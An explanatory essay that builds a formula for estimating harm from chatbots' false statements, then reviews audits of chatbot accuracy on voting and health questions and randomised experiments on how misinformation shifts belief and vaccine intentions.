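# Estimating the harm from chatbots' false statements with research on misinformation

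## What a harm estimate is made of

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary prose using large language models, which learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text. Some of what chatbots tell people is false. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), an early survey of the dangers, already listed bad medical and legal advice. Use has grown a great deal since then. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says more than 230 million people a week ask it for health and wellness advice, according to a medical journal's editorial, *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). Counting false answers doesn't measure their harm, because a false answer harms people mostly through what they do as a result.

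*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the ill effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. Too much bromide causes bromism, a poisoning that affects the mind and skin. Doctors saw it far more often a century ago, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide. The man's bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, far above the normal maximum of 7.3. He became paranoid, had auditory and visual hallucinations, and spent three weeks in hospital, but recovered.

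The case involves a false statement, a belief, an action and an injury, and every step before the injury is uncertain. The doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and said that context matters, but gave no specific health warning. They suspect that the swap the man read about was meant for something like cleaning, in which case the statement was true for that purpose but badly false as dietary advice. It is also unclear how firmly he believed it, since he was running what the doctors call a personal experiment, and he had decided to give up chloride before he asked. Nor do we know what he would have eaten if ChatGPT had not existed. The doctors think it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have mentioned sodium bromide, but he may well have used a search engine instead.

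Most people who read something false are presumably not harmed by it, because they doubt it, ask a pharmacist or forget it. For this reason, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the medical literature, treats exposure, belief, behaviour and clinical harm as separate levels of evidence, and evidence of one is not evidence of the next.

### The formula

Getting from one man to a population takes a multiplication:

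expected harm = conversations × share containing a consequential false statement × added probability that the user acts on it × harm per action

or, in symbols,

H = N × s × a × h

N is the number of conversations of some kind over some period, such as all health conversations in a year. The share s covers only consequential false statements, meaning those that could hurt someone who acted on them. A wrong birth date for a composer does not count. Because N counts conversations, s has to be the share of conversations that contain such a statement. If 1% of a chatbot's individual claims are false and a conversation contains 20 claims, then about 18% of conversations contain at least one false claim, assuming the errors are independent. Multiplying N by 1% instead of 18% would make the estimate too low by a factor of about 18.

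The last term, h, can be in any suitable unit, such as days in hospital, years of healthy life, or money. It should reflect how lasting the damage is. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists reversibility among the factors that determine how severe misinformation's impact is. Bromism is mild by that standard, since the poisoning can clear completely once the person stops taking bromide and gets treatment.

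Research on social media has already used the same logic. Jennifer Allen, who studied vaccine content on Facebook, said in MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) that "potential harm results from the combination of persuasion and exposure." In the formula, N × s is the exposure, and a is persuasion that leads to an act.

Multiplying the four averages gives the right answer only if the four factors vary independently, and they probably don't. If people dismiss the most dangerous falsehoods, the product overstates the harm. It understates the harm if frightened, seriously ill people ask the questions that chatbots answer worst and also follow the answers most closely. Calculating the harm separately for each kind of question and user, then adding up the results, fixes this problem.

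### What "added" means

The word "added" does a lot of the work. It means added relative to the counterfactual, which is what the user would have believed or done without the chatbot, for example after a web search:

a = P(acts, given the false statement) − P(acts, in the counterfactual)

A person who would have found and followed the same bad advice on a forum contributes nothing to *a*. People who work on AI policy reason the same way about "marginal risk". Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked how much AI models with freely downloadable weights increase the risk of misuse beyond that from technology people already have.

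Choosing the baseline is hard. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a "boiling frog" problem. If assessors compare each new system only with the one before it, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody approved. A similar problem arises when the baseline is web search. Search engines now show AI-generated summaries, and the editorial on health advice reports failings in those too, so a chatbot may compare well with web search partly because web search has got worse.

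It helps to split a once more. Suppose that a false statement changes what people do only by changing what they believe. Write b₁ for the probability that a person holds the false belief after reading the statement and b₀ for the probability in the counterfactual; write q₁ for the probability that a believer acts and q₀ for the probability that a non-believer does the same thing anyway. Then

a = (b₁ − b₀) × (q₁ − q₀)

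Both brackets are fractions, so a is smaller than either of them unless one equals 1. A study that measures only the change in belief measures the first bracket, and anyone who reads its result as a change in behaviour is assuming that the second equals 1. The supposition that action depends on belief can also fail, since a man who tries bromide to see what happens may act with very little belief.

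### Gross harm and net effect

H accounts for the counterfactual, but it is still a gross figure because it leaves out the good that chatbots do. The net effect is the benefit from true answers minus the harm from false ones. One can estimate the benefit with a similar formula, by multiplying the number of conversations by the share with a useful true statement, the added probability of acting on it, and the benefit per action.

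A chatbot that causes more gross harm than another can still have a better net effect. One chatbot might wrongly reassure a few people with chest pain but send many more to hospital who would otherwise have waited until morning. It causes gross harm, but its net effect is a benefit. Another might have a lower error rate and cause less gross harm, but if people use it in place of a nurse's telephone line that makes hardly any errors, its net effect could easily be harmful.

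This also matters for remedies. *But it sounded confident*, a study of how people use medical advice from chatbots, points out that misplaced scepticism can damage health just as misplaced trust can. A warning that makes users doubt everything a chatbot tells them reduces both the harm and the benefit. The gross figure is still useful, because it shows developers which errors to fix and because good advice given to other people does not undo the harm to the man in the bromide case.

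### False statements, misinformation, disinformation

A false statement is a claim by a chatbot that the best available evidence contradicts, whether or not anyone meant to mislead. Judging a claim requires reading it together with the question, as the bromide case shows. The definition excludes omissions, so an estimate based only on false statements will miss the harm they cause. The editorial on health advice describes a test of four chatbots in which the failures included a recommendation that infants drink water, which is a false statement. The chatbots' failures also included missing emergency precautions about miscarriage, an omission that could hurt someone just as badly.

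Misinformation is false or misleading information in circulation, whatever the intent behind it. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín et al., 2023), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, uses a similar definition. *False and Misleading Information* (Baird, Zhang et al., 2026), a review for the UK's Government Office for Science, uses the word only for material that people share without intent to harm. Researchers also disagree about whether true but misleading content counts as misinformation.

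Disinformation requires an intent to deceive or do harm. Intent is hard to prove, and Baird and colleagues note that it changes as the material spreads, because the second person to share a lie may sincerely believe it. If someone instructs a chatbot to argue for a claim they know to be false, that is disinformation under most definitions, but a chatbot's mistake about a drug dose is not. A wrong dose does the same harm to the person who takes it whether or not the falsehood was deliberate, but a chatbot arguing for a falsehood may well be more persuasive than one that has made a mistake.

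### How studies get at cause

The causal effect of a false statement on a person is the difference between what happened after they read it and what would have happened if they hadn't. Nobody can observe both, so every study has to find a substitute for the unobserved outcome. Studies differ mainly in how good that substitute is.

In a randomised experiment, researchers decide by chance who sees the false claim and who sees something else. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average in traits such as age, politics and gullibility, so any later difference beyond what chance would produce comes from the claim. This is the strongest evidence about cause, but it applies only to the outcome the researchers measured, which is usually a belief or an intention (what people say they will do) minutes after reading. No ethics board would let researchers give people dangerous advice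 to see whether it injured them.

Natural experiments are the next best source of evidence. Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health interventions*, define them as events outside researchers' control that split a population into exposed and unexposed groups. NIHR ARC West (2025), a British health research centre, gives Scotland's minimum price for alcohol as one example. With false information, a hill might block a radio signal from one village but not the next. Such studies can measure real behaviour in large populations, and even deaths. But researchers must assume that exposure was unrelated to everything else that affects the outcome. Villages behind hills may also be poorer or further from a clinic, and researchers have to rule that out by argument and by checking, because they did not assign the exposure at random.

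Correlational studies compare people who encountered misinformation with people who did not, or track whether exposure and an outcome rise and fall together. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a finding that exposure to foreign disinformation campaigns predicts lower vaccine uptake around the world. The campaigns may have put people off vaccines, or they may flourish in countries where people already distrusted the health ministry. It can also be unclear which causes which, since distrust of medicine may lead people to misinformation and misinformation may make people distrust medicine. A correlation can be a reason to look for a causal effect, but it is seldom enough to determine how large the effect is.

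A case report, like the one about bromide, is evidence that a route to harm is plausible. It has no comparison group and no denominator, so it cannot give a rate.

### Units

Experimenters often report results in percentage points, the unit for a difference between two percentages. If 50% of a control group intend to get vaccinated and 44% of those who read a false claim do, the claim lowered intention by 6 percentage points. Relative to the control group's 50%, that is a fall of 12%, and the two figures are easy to confuse. Effects can also be helpful. The review of health misinformation describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues with 554 people. Discussing a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a language model lowered confidence in the theory by 7.88 percentage points when participants knew they were talking to an AI, and by 13.76 when they thought they were talking to a human.

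When studies use different scales, researchers convert the results into a standardised effect size, d, by dividing the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. A version corrected for small samples is called g. Suppose people rate a false claim from 0 to 100. If the control group averages 40, the group that read the claim averages 45, and the standard deviation is 25, then d = 5/25 = 0.2, which researchers by convention call small.

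An effect size d must be converted before it goes into the formula, because a is a difference in probability. The conversion depends on the starting probability. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations raises the share above some threshold from 50% to about 58%, but from 10% to only about 14%. The same d therefore adds fewer percentage points for a rash act that few people would contemplate.

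### Why turn to research on misinformation

The most direct way to estimate harm would be to follow many people who received false answers and count what happened to them, but hardly anyone has done this. The review of health misinformation finds a lack of direct evidence on whether incorrect AI advice leads to delayed treatment, misused medication, hospital stays or deaths. Most of the studies it covers test only the answers. Harm does occur, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites documented misdiagnoses, mistakes in legal briefs and financial losses, but a rate of harm can't be calculated from these incidents alone.

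Harm is hard to estimate partly because conversations are private and outside researchers rarely see them. Two users who ask the same thing can also receive different replies. The models keep changing too. The man with the bromide was using ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, and according to the same safety report, fabricated answers have generally become less likely since January 2025. Even a careful count of injuries from the older models would therefore already be a poor guide to the harm from current ones.

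False posts, headlines and broadcasts are easier to study than chatbots' false statements because the text stays fixed, thousands of people see the same words, and there is sometimes a record of how many. Baird and colleagues found 228 reviews of research on false and misleading information, each covering many studies, and 159 of the reviews dealt with its impacts. Even so, van der Linden and colleagues wrote in 2023 of a "notable lack of direct experimental evidence" connecting exposure to observable changes in behaviour. This literature can supply estimates for a, the term that tests of chatbots' accuracy do not measure. Nearly all of these estimates come from static messages, which a reader cannot question, so using them for chatbots assumes that people respond in much the same way to an answer they asked for.

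## How often chatbots give false answers that people might act on

Published error rates for chatbots run from below 1% to 90%, so a harm estimate depends heavily on the figure chosen for s, the share of conversations that contain a consequential false statement. Much of the spread comes from the tests rather than the chatbots, because testers ask different questions, count different things as errors and divide by different totals.

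### Voting questions

The US midterm elections of November 2026 prompted many tests of chatbots. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, written for The Washington Post, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. Of these guides, 48% did not say which congressional district the address was in. Among those that did, 22% named the wrong one, and so told voters to consider candidates they couldn't vote for.

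Out of every 100 guides, about 48 named no district, 41 named the right one and 11 named the wrong one. The error rate is 22% among guides that named a district, or 11% among all guides. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, gave the error rate as nearly 48%, but a guide that names no district makes no false statement about the district. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity had the fewest wrong districts mainly because they seldom named any. Some guides had other errors, such as a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist, so more than 11% of guides contained a false statement.

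In June 2026, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*) asked the free versions of six models ordinary voter questions about ten states, with web search turned on. In English, 29% of the answers had problems: 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were out of date and 6% were inaccurate in some other way. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, compared with 64% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Outdated and inaccurate answers together were 12% of the total in English and 18% in Spanish. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave election day as 4 November, a day late.

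A study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots in October, and McQue covered it for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the results. On voting logistics, 13.9% of answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Across all the study's questions, the error rate was 5.1%, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026). Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date one time in three, and ChatGPT's one time in ten, which fits the June results. Anthropic objected that the researchers had partly used Claude's API, a connection for software developers,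 where some safeguards may have been off. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar.

An earlier test gave lower figures. CyberScoop reported that in autumn 2025 the nonprofit States United found verifiable factual errors in 6.9% of answers from Google's AI and 8.2% of those from ChatGPT. States United's *AI and Elections* lists 216 answers from Google's AI and 281 from ChatGPT, so about 15 and 23 answers contained errors, too few to show which system was more accurate.

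Chatbots often do better when the question itself contains a well-known falsehood. De la Fuente and colleagues also asked leading questions built on disputed claims, such as claims about voting machines, and no model endorsed the claims more than 4% of the time. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots did well on 30 questions that reporters and the ratings company NewsGuard wrote based on recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. A year earlier, NewsGuard's own audit, which used different questions, had found chatbots spreading falsehoods 35% of the time, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*.

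Chatbots may still be unreliable on fresh rumours. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, counted 39 major errors in five months of asking chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Some of the chatbots later corrected themselves. Calculating an error rate would require the number of questions asked.

### Health questions

The most widely reported health audit, by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues, appeared in BMJ Open in April 2026. In February 2025, the researchers asked each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Experts in each subject rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026).

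The title of TagTeam's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* overstates this result, because an answer could be problematic without being false. For example, Tiller faulted Grok for "elements of false balance" on COVID-19 vaccines. The article also ranks Grok worst, with 58% of its answers problematic, compared with 52% of ChatGPT's. Each chatbot gave 50 answers, so Grok had only three more problematic answers than ChatGPT (29 versus 26), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

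Another slip is in the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?*, which reports that one in five of the wrong answers was dangerous. The 19.6% is a share of all the answers, so about two in five of the problematic answers were highly problematic. Taken literally, the newspaper's wording implies that 10% of all answers were dangerous, which is half the true figure.

### Real traffic

Developers can see what people actually ask chatbots, which outside auditors rarely can. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives error rates for models in use around the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o, an older model, made at least one major false claim in 20.6% of its answers, compared with 4.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it replies.

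OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, released that December, on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had a language model with web access look for errors in the answers. According to Aigazine's report on the system card, the safety document that developers publish with a new model, GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of its claims wrong and made a major error in 5.8% of its answers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* warns that models used to detect errors may make errors themselves.

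The December figures also include GPT-5 Thinking, with 1.1% of claims wrong and a major error in 7.3% of answers. In OpenAI's earlier chart, the same model had 4.5% of claims wrong and a major error in 4.8% of answers. The rate of wrong claims fell by about three-quarters while the rate of major errors rose by about half, probably because the prompts, settings or grading differed. A change of a few percentage points between tests is weak evidence that a model has got better or worse.

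System cards from 2026 are less helpful for estimating s. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors on them than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI warns that error rates on such conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use. Other announcements give only relative changes. According to Peters's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, OpenAI said in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 Instant, by then ChatGPT's default model, made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes medical, legal and financial prompts. That could be a fall from 10% of claims to just under 5%, or from 1% to just under 0.5%.

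### One chatbot, several rates

GPT-5 Thinking's figures in OpenAI's earlier chart show how far the denominator can move an error rate. The model got 4.5% of its claims wrong and averaged 7.2 correct claims per answer. Correct claims were 95.5% of the total, so an average answer had 7.2 / 0.955 ≈ 7.5 claims in it. If every answer had that many and errors fell at random, the share of answers with at least one false claim would be

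1 − 0.955^7.5 ≈ 29%

OpenAI's figure of 4.8% is much lower because it covers only major errors, and perhaps also because errors cluster in the same answers. If each conversation has five answers and errors in one answer don't affect the next, then 1 − 0.952^5 ≈ 22% of conversations have a major error, and about 82% have at least one error of any kind.

| GPT-5 Thinking | Any false claim | Major false claim |
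|---|---|---|
| Per claim | 4.5% | not reported |
| Per answer | about 29% (calculated) | 4.8% |
| Per five-answer conversation | about 82% (calculated) | about 22% (calculated) |

The calculated figures are probably too high, because errors that cluster in the same conversations affect a smaller share of conversations. For example, a user who asks five questions about an obscure drug may get five bad answers, while another who asks about boiling eggs gets none. If every answer in a conversation had a major error or none did, the rate per conversation would be 4.8%, the same as the rate per answer. For this chatbot, the share of five-answer conversations with a major error could therefore be anywhere from about 5% to 22%, depending on how errors cluster.

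Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error, which can partly offset gains in the reliability of each claim. On conversations that users had flagged for errors, GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its answers were only 3% less likely to contain an error. karozieminski explains on Substack that GPT-5.5 includes more facts in each answer.

Some studies use yet another denominator. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, which tested answers about a skin condition, defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of a chatbot's references that are fabricated, and reports a range of 18.2% to 50% for ChatGPT-5.2. This is compatible with 0.8% of claims being false in ordinary use, since most answers don't need a list of references.

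### Why audits and real traffic differ

Auditors tend to pick questions that chatbots are likely to get wrong. Tiller's team wrote prompts designed to push the models towards bad advice, such as "How much raw milk should I drink for health benefits?" De la Fuente and colleagues chose states partly because their election rules had recently changed or were in dispute, and say their results shouldn't be read as typical of the whole country. Choosing questions this way is sensible for finding faults, but it makes the average error rate higher than ordinary users would see.

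Many audits also count faults other than false statements. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to four chatbots and found a factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections. When Forum AI also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90% failed. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists assess about 3,000 answers to news questions. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers but major inaccuracies in 20%, and sourcing was the most common fault.

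The scores in Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* measure error rates even less directly. In September 2025 the British consumer group put 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools, and its experts reviewed 228 answers. Meta AI scored 55% overall, ChatGPT 64% and Perplexity 71%. These scores combine accuracy with relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, so ChatGPT's 64% doesn't mean that 36% of its answers were wrong.

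Audits are often out of date by the time they appear. Fourteen months passed between Tiller's tests and their publication, and ChatGPT's main model in February 2025 was GPT-4o, which made major errors in a fifth of its answers to real traffic. Newer models do much better. Testing free models, as de la Fuente and colleagues did, is easier to defend because a great many people use only those.

Some differences between audits and real use could make chatbots look more accurate in audits. Auditors usually write clear questions and stop after one reply, whereas a worried person may leave out the symptom that matters. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a study in which 21 models worked through 29 medical cases. The models got the diagnosis wrong 80% of the time when they had only sparse early details, but performed well with fuller information. Real patients' descriptions of their illness may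 well be closer to those early details.

Audits also can't measure how often people ask the questions they test. Anthropic says that users asked who or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in one week of September 2026. Survey estimates of election use vary widely. Schaul and Duncan cite a survey in which two in five Americans had looked up election information with AI, while Wilkins cites a Pew Research Center survey that puts the share of voters using chatbots for it at 8%. Someone estimating harm from voting errors could therefore get the number of people exposed wrong by a factor of five, even before considering accuracy.

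### Which errors could hurt someone

Muse Spark's wrong election day is a consequential false statement, because a person who trusted it would lose their vote. A wrong congressional district is usually less serious, since the voter may have read up on the wrong candidates but still gets the right ballot at the polling station. In an example with a financial cost, researchers at Which? asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", though the limit on these tax-free British savings accounts is £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules.

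Researchers grade severity in several ways. Tiller's experts used a three-grade scale, from non-problematic to highly problematic. In AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024), experts rated the harm of election answers separately from their completeness and bias, and judged 40% of the answers harmful. The June voting audit sorts answers by type of fault, which is a poor guide to consequences. De la Fuente and colleagues say that the outdated and inaccurate answers, 12% of the total, could meaningfully mislead voters. But they define an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline, and another 16% of answers were incomplete. Most of those are omissions rather than false statements, so 12% is the figure to use for s here, but it understates the danger to voters.

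OpenAI's "major" errors are different again. A major error presumably matters to the answer, but it needn't matter to anyone's health or money.

In studies that separate serious faults from the rest, the serious ones are a minority. In the October voting study, 13.9% of answers had errors, and about two in five of those (5.9% of all answers) could mislead a voter. Tiller's audit found the same proportion. The rosacea paper cites a test of four older chatbots by Draelos and colleagues, in which the share of problematic answers to patients' questions ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama. Unsafe answers ranged from 5% for Claude to 13% for Llama and GPT-4o, so about a quarter of Claude's problematic answers and about a third of Llama's were unsafe.

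These grades describe what could happen if someone followed the advice, which suits the formula because a already covers the chance that they will. If a grader marks a dangerous answer as mild because nobody would believe it, the user's scepticism is counted twice in the estimate.

If between a quarter and two-fifths of the major errors in ordinary ChatGPT traffic are consequential, as in these audits, GPT-5.2 Thinking's major-error rate of 5.8% would mean that roughly 1.5% to 2.3% of its answers contain a consequential false statement. This estimate is probably too high for ChatGPT as a whole, because the audits covered health and voting, where mistakes matter more than in most conversations. It could be too low for health questions if chatbots make more errors on them than on other topics.

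## How much reading a false claim changes belief and intention

In the formula, b₁ − b₀ is the rise in belief that a false statement causes. Psychologists have measured this rise in many randomised experiments, usually by showing people a fixed article, post or headline and questioning them soon afterwards. *Impact of Exposure to Health Misinformation on Belief in Health Misinformation* (Schmid and Bauer, 2025) pooled 31 effects from 14 such studies with 18,115 participants. Compared with a neutral control group, exposure to health misinformation raised belief in it by an average of g = 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.38).

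If belief scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.24 means that about 59% of people who read a false claim believe it more strongly than the average person who hasn't read it. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. If 30% of people would believe a claim anyway, reading it raises that share to about 39%, so about 9 in every 100 readers believe the claim because they read it. The confidence interval runs from about 4 to 14 readers in every 100.

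The average combines very different effects for long and short messages. Schmid and Bauer found an effect of 0.41 for longer misinformation (interval 0.27 to 0.55) but only 0.06 for shorter statements (−0.08 to 0.20), so shorter statements may have no effect.

| Share who would believe the claim anyway | After a short message (g = 0.06) | Average (g = 0.24) | After a long message (g = 0.41) |
|---|---|---|---|
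| 10% | 11% | 15% | 19% |
| 30% | 32% | 39% | 45% |
| 50% | 52% | 59% | 66% |

Longer messages have more room for reasons and evidence, which may be why they persuade more people. But different researchers wrote the messages, on different subjects, so something other than length could explain the gap. It is also unclear which column applies to chatbots. Their answers are usually much longer than a headline, but the false part may be a single sentence in an otherwise accurate reply.

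Van der Linden and colleagues describe misinformation's effects on belief as "typically very large", which is hard to reconcile with a g of 0.24. But *Debunking*, an older meta-analysis with 6,878 participants, put the effect of presenting misinformation at d = 2.41 to 3.08. Even the lower figure would raise the share of believers from 10% to 87%. The effects are probably this large because experiments on debunking often use an invented event, such as a warehouse fire, which participants know about only from the text in front of them and have no reason to doubt. Most people have already heard a good deal about vaccines, so one more claim changes their beliefs less. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar drug is arguably closer to the reader of the warehouse story, in which case 0.24 is too low for them.

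### Smaller effects on attitudes and intentions

Belief in a claim is the easiest thing for misinformation to change. *The Psychological Impacts and Message Features of Health Misinformation* (Schmid, Altay and Scherer, 2023) reviewed 64 randomised trials with 37,552 participants. Some trials tested several messages, which gave 82 usable tests. In 40 of them (49%), the message harmed at least one factor thought to shape behaviour, such as knowledge, attitudes or intentions. The other 42 found no effect, mixed results or an effect in the opposite direction.

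| What the researchers measured | Tests | Tests that found damage | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and belief | 53 | 23 | 43% |
| Attitudes | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Intentions | 31 | 7 | 23% |

The overall figure of 49% is the share of tests with a statistically significant result, meaning one that chance alone would seldom produce. It is not the share of people whom misinformation harms, or the chance that a false message works. It is higher than any figure in the table because a test that measured several outcomes counted if it found damage to any one of them. Whether a result is significant also depends heavily on how many people took part. Schmid, Altay and Scherer calculate that a trial needs about 620 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2, and most of the tests had fewer. By the same method, a trial with 200 participants would miss an effect of that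 size about six times in ten. Many of the "no effect" results may therefore be small effects that the trials had too few participants to detect.

Other problems raise the count. Journals may be less willing to publish null results. Also, 10 of the 40 damaging effects appeared only under certain conditions or in certain groups, such as current smokers but not former ones, and researchers who check enough subgroups will eventually find an effect in one by chance.

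Only two tests measured behaviour. In one, Americans who had seen climate misinformation signed an environmental petition less often. In the other, vaccine misinformation made no difference to whether people wrote a comment in response. No trial measured a health behaviour such as getting vaccinated, so the trials can't show how often people act on a changed intention. The trials also covered few of the subjects patients ask about. Schmid, Altay and Scherer found little on medication or nutrition and nothing on alcohol, exercise or antibiotics.

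In experiments outside medicine, false claims also affected belief more than other outcomes. In *The gateway (mis)belief model*, climate misinformation lowered people's estimates of the scientific consensus by about 7 percentage points in one experiment and 9 in another. In the first experiment, it had no clear effect on how worried people were or whether they supported action. *"Fake news" may have limited effects beyond increasing beliefs in false claims* describes an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read either one of two false political stories or an article about food shortly before the 2018 midterm elections. The false stories made people more likely to believe their central claims but had no measurable effect on feelings about the parties or the media. They did make people say they were more likely to vote, whichever party the story favoured. These effects may be underestimates,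 because a programming error had given every participant a lesson in spotting false news beforehand.

### Experiments on COVID-19 vaccines

The best-known evidence that misinformation changes a health intention comes from Sahil Loomba and colleagues, who surveyed 8,000 people in the UK and the US in September 2020, before either country had approved a COVID-19 vaccine. According to Dunning's *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine*, 3,000 people in each country saw misinformation that had circulated widely on social media that summer, and 1,000 saw factual information about a COVID-19 vaccine. The researchers asked participants before and after they saw this material whether they would accept a vaccine.

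Beforehand, 54.1% of the British participants and 42.5% of the Americans said they would "definitely" accept a vaccine. In Loomba's paper, misinformation lowered these shares by 6.2 and 6.4 percentage points respectively, relative to the group that read factual information. On the bell-curve assumption, each fall is a shift of about 0.16 standard deviations, somewhat smaller than Schmid and Bauer's average effect on belief. Not everyone who stopped saying "definitely" had decided to refuse. Around 30% of participants in each country were already unsure but leaning towards yes, and a person who moved into that group may well have had the vaccine anyway.

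Greene and Murphy found weaker effects in *Quantifying the Effects of Fake News on Behavior* (2021), with 3,746 participants. In May 2020, according to their article in The Conversation, readers of an Irish news website each saw four true stories about the pandemic and two of four invented ones. The invented stories were that coffee might protect against the virus, that chilli peppers might ease its symptoms, that drug companies were hiding a vaccine's side effects, and that people with ties to Cambridge Analytica, a firm known for misusing Facebook data, had developed Ireland's contact-tracing app.

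People who read the story about the app reported being 5% less willing to download it, which doesn't mean that 5% of them refused. The vaccine story had no significant effect on intentions to get vaccinated.

Greene and Murphy then studied vaccines more closely with two colleagues in *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent et al., 2022). They ran three experiments in June and July 2021 with people who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine. In the first, 1,269 people saw either three true, neutral headlines or two of those and an invented one about vaccines. One invented headline was about a former Pfizer employee dying in a suspicious crash just before revealing the vaccine's side effects. On a scale from 1 to 7, intention to get vaccinated averaged 4.99 among people who saw an anti-vaccine headline, 5.01 among those who saw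 a pro-vaccine one and 4.96 among those who saw only neutral headlines.

Perhaps the false headlines were unconvincing, so the second experiment used true ones, such as a report on rare blood clots. True anti-vaccine headlines didn't lower intentions either. The third experiment showed the false headlines twice, about three days apart, to make them more believable. This worked for the anti-vaccine headlines, whose accuracy ratings rose from 2.18 to 2.56 out of 5 (d = 0.33), but vaccination intentions did not fall. If anything, they were slightly higher than in the control group.

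De Saint Laurent and colleagues also report that people's belief in the false headline they saw was unrelated to their intention to get vaccinated, with a correlation of −0.02. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation seems to combine anti-vaccine and pro-vaccine headlines. Its sample size matches the number of people who saw a false headline of either kind. If people who believed the anti-vaccine headlines were less keen on the vaccine and people who believed the pro-vaccine headlines were keener, the two relationships would cancel out.

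Porter, Velez and Wood (2023), in *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, tested false claims on 10,600 people that same summer, including the claim that some COVID-19 vaccines alter human DNA. The false claims lowered the accuracy of people's beliefs by 0.09 on a scale from 1 to 4, but Porter and colleagues detected no effect on intention to get vaccinated.

Porter and colleagues could reliably detect a change in intention only if it was at least 0.27 standard deviations, so they would probably have missed an effect the size of Loomba's, a fall of 0.16. De Saint Laurent and colleagues were more likely to detect it. If the groups in their first experiment were equal in size, a rough 95% interval for the effect of an anti-vaccine headline runs from a fall of 0.12 standard deviations to a rise of 0.15, which just excludes Loomba's result. Chance may explain some of the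 difference between these results, but the studies' designs probably matter too.

### Why the results differ

The studies' participants also differed in what they had already heard. De Saint Laurent and colleagues suggest that most of their participants had made up their minds about COVID-19 vaccines by June 2021, and that it is easier to form an opinion than to change one. Loomba's participants were judging a vaccine that wasn't yet available to them. Prior exposure also affects the control group. In Porter's experiment, 36% of the control group already believed the claim about DNA, and 51% believed that the Gates Foundation would profit enormously from the vaccines. When a claim has spread that widely, an experiment measures the effect of hearing it again, which can be tiny even if the first hearing did a lot of damage. Misinformation had no detectable effect on the beliefs of the most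 sceptical third of Porter's participants, perhaps because they had already heard it.

But timing can't be the whole explanation. Greene and Murphy's story about hidden side effects did not change intentions in May 2020, four months before Loomba's survey.

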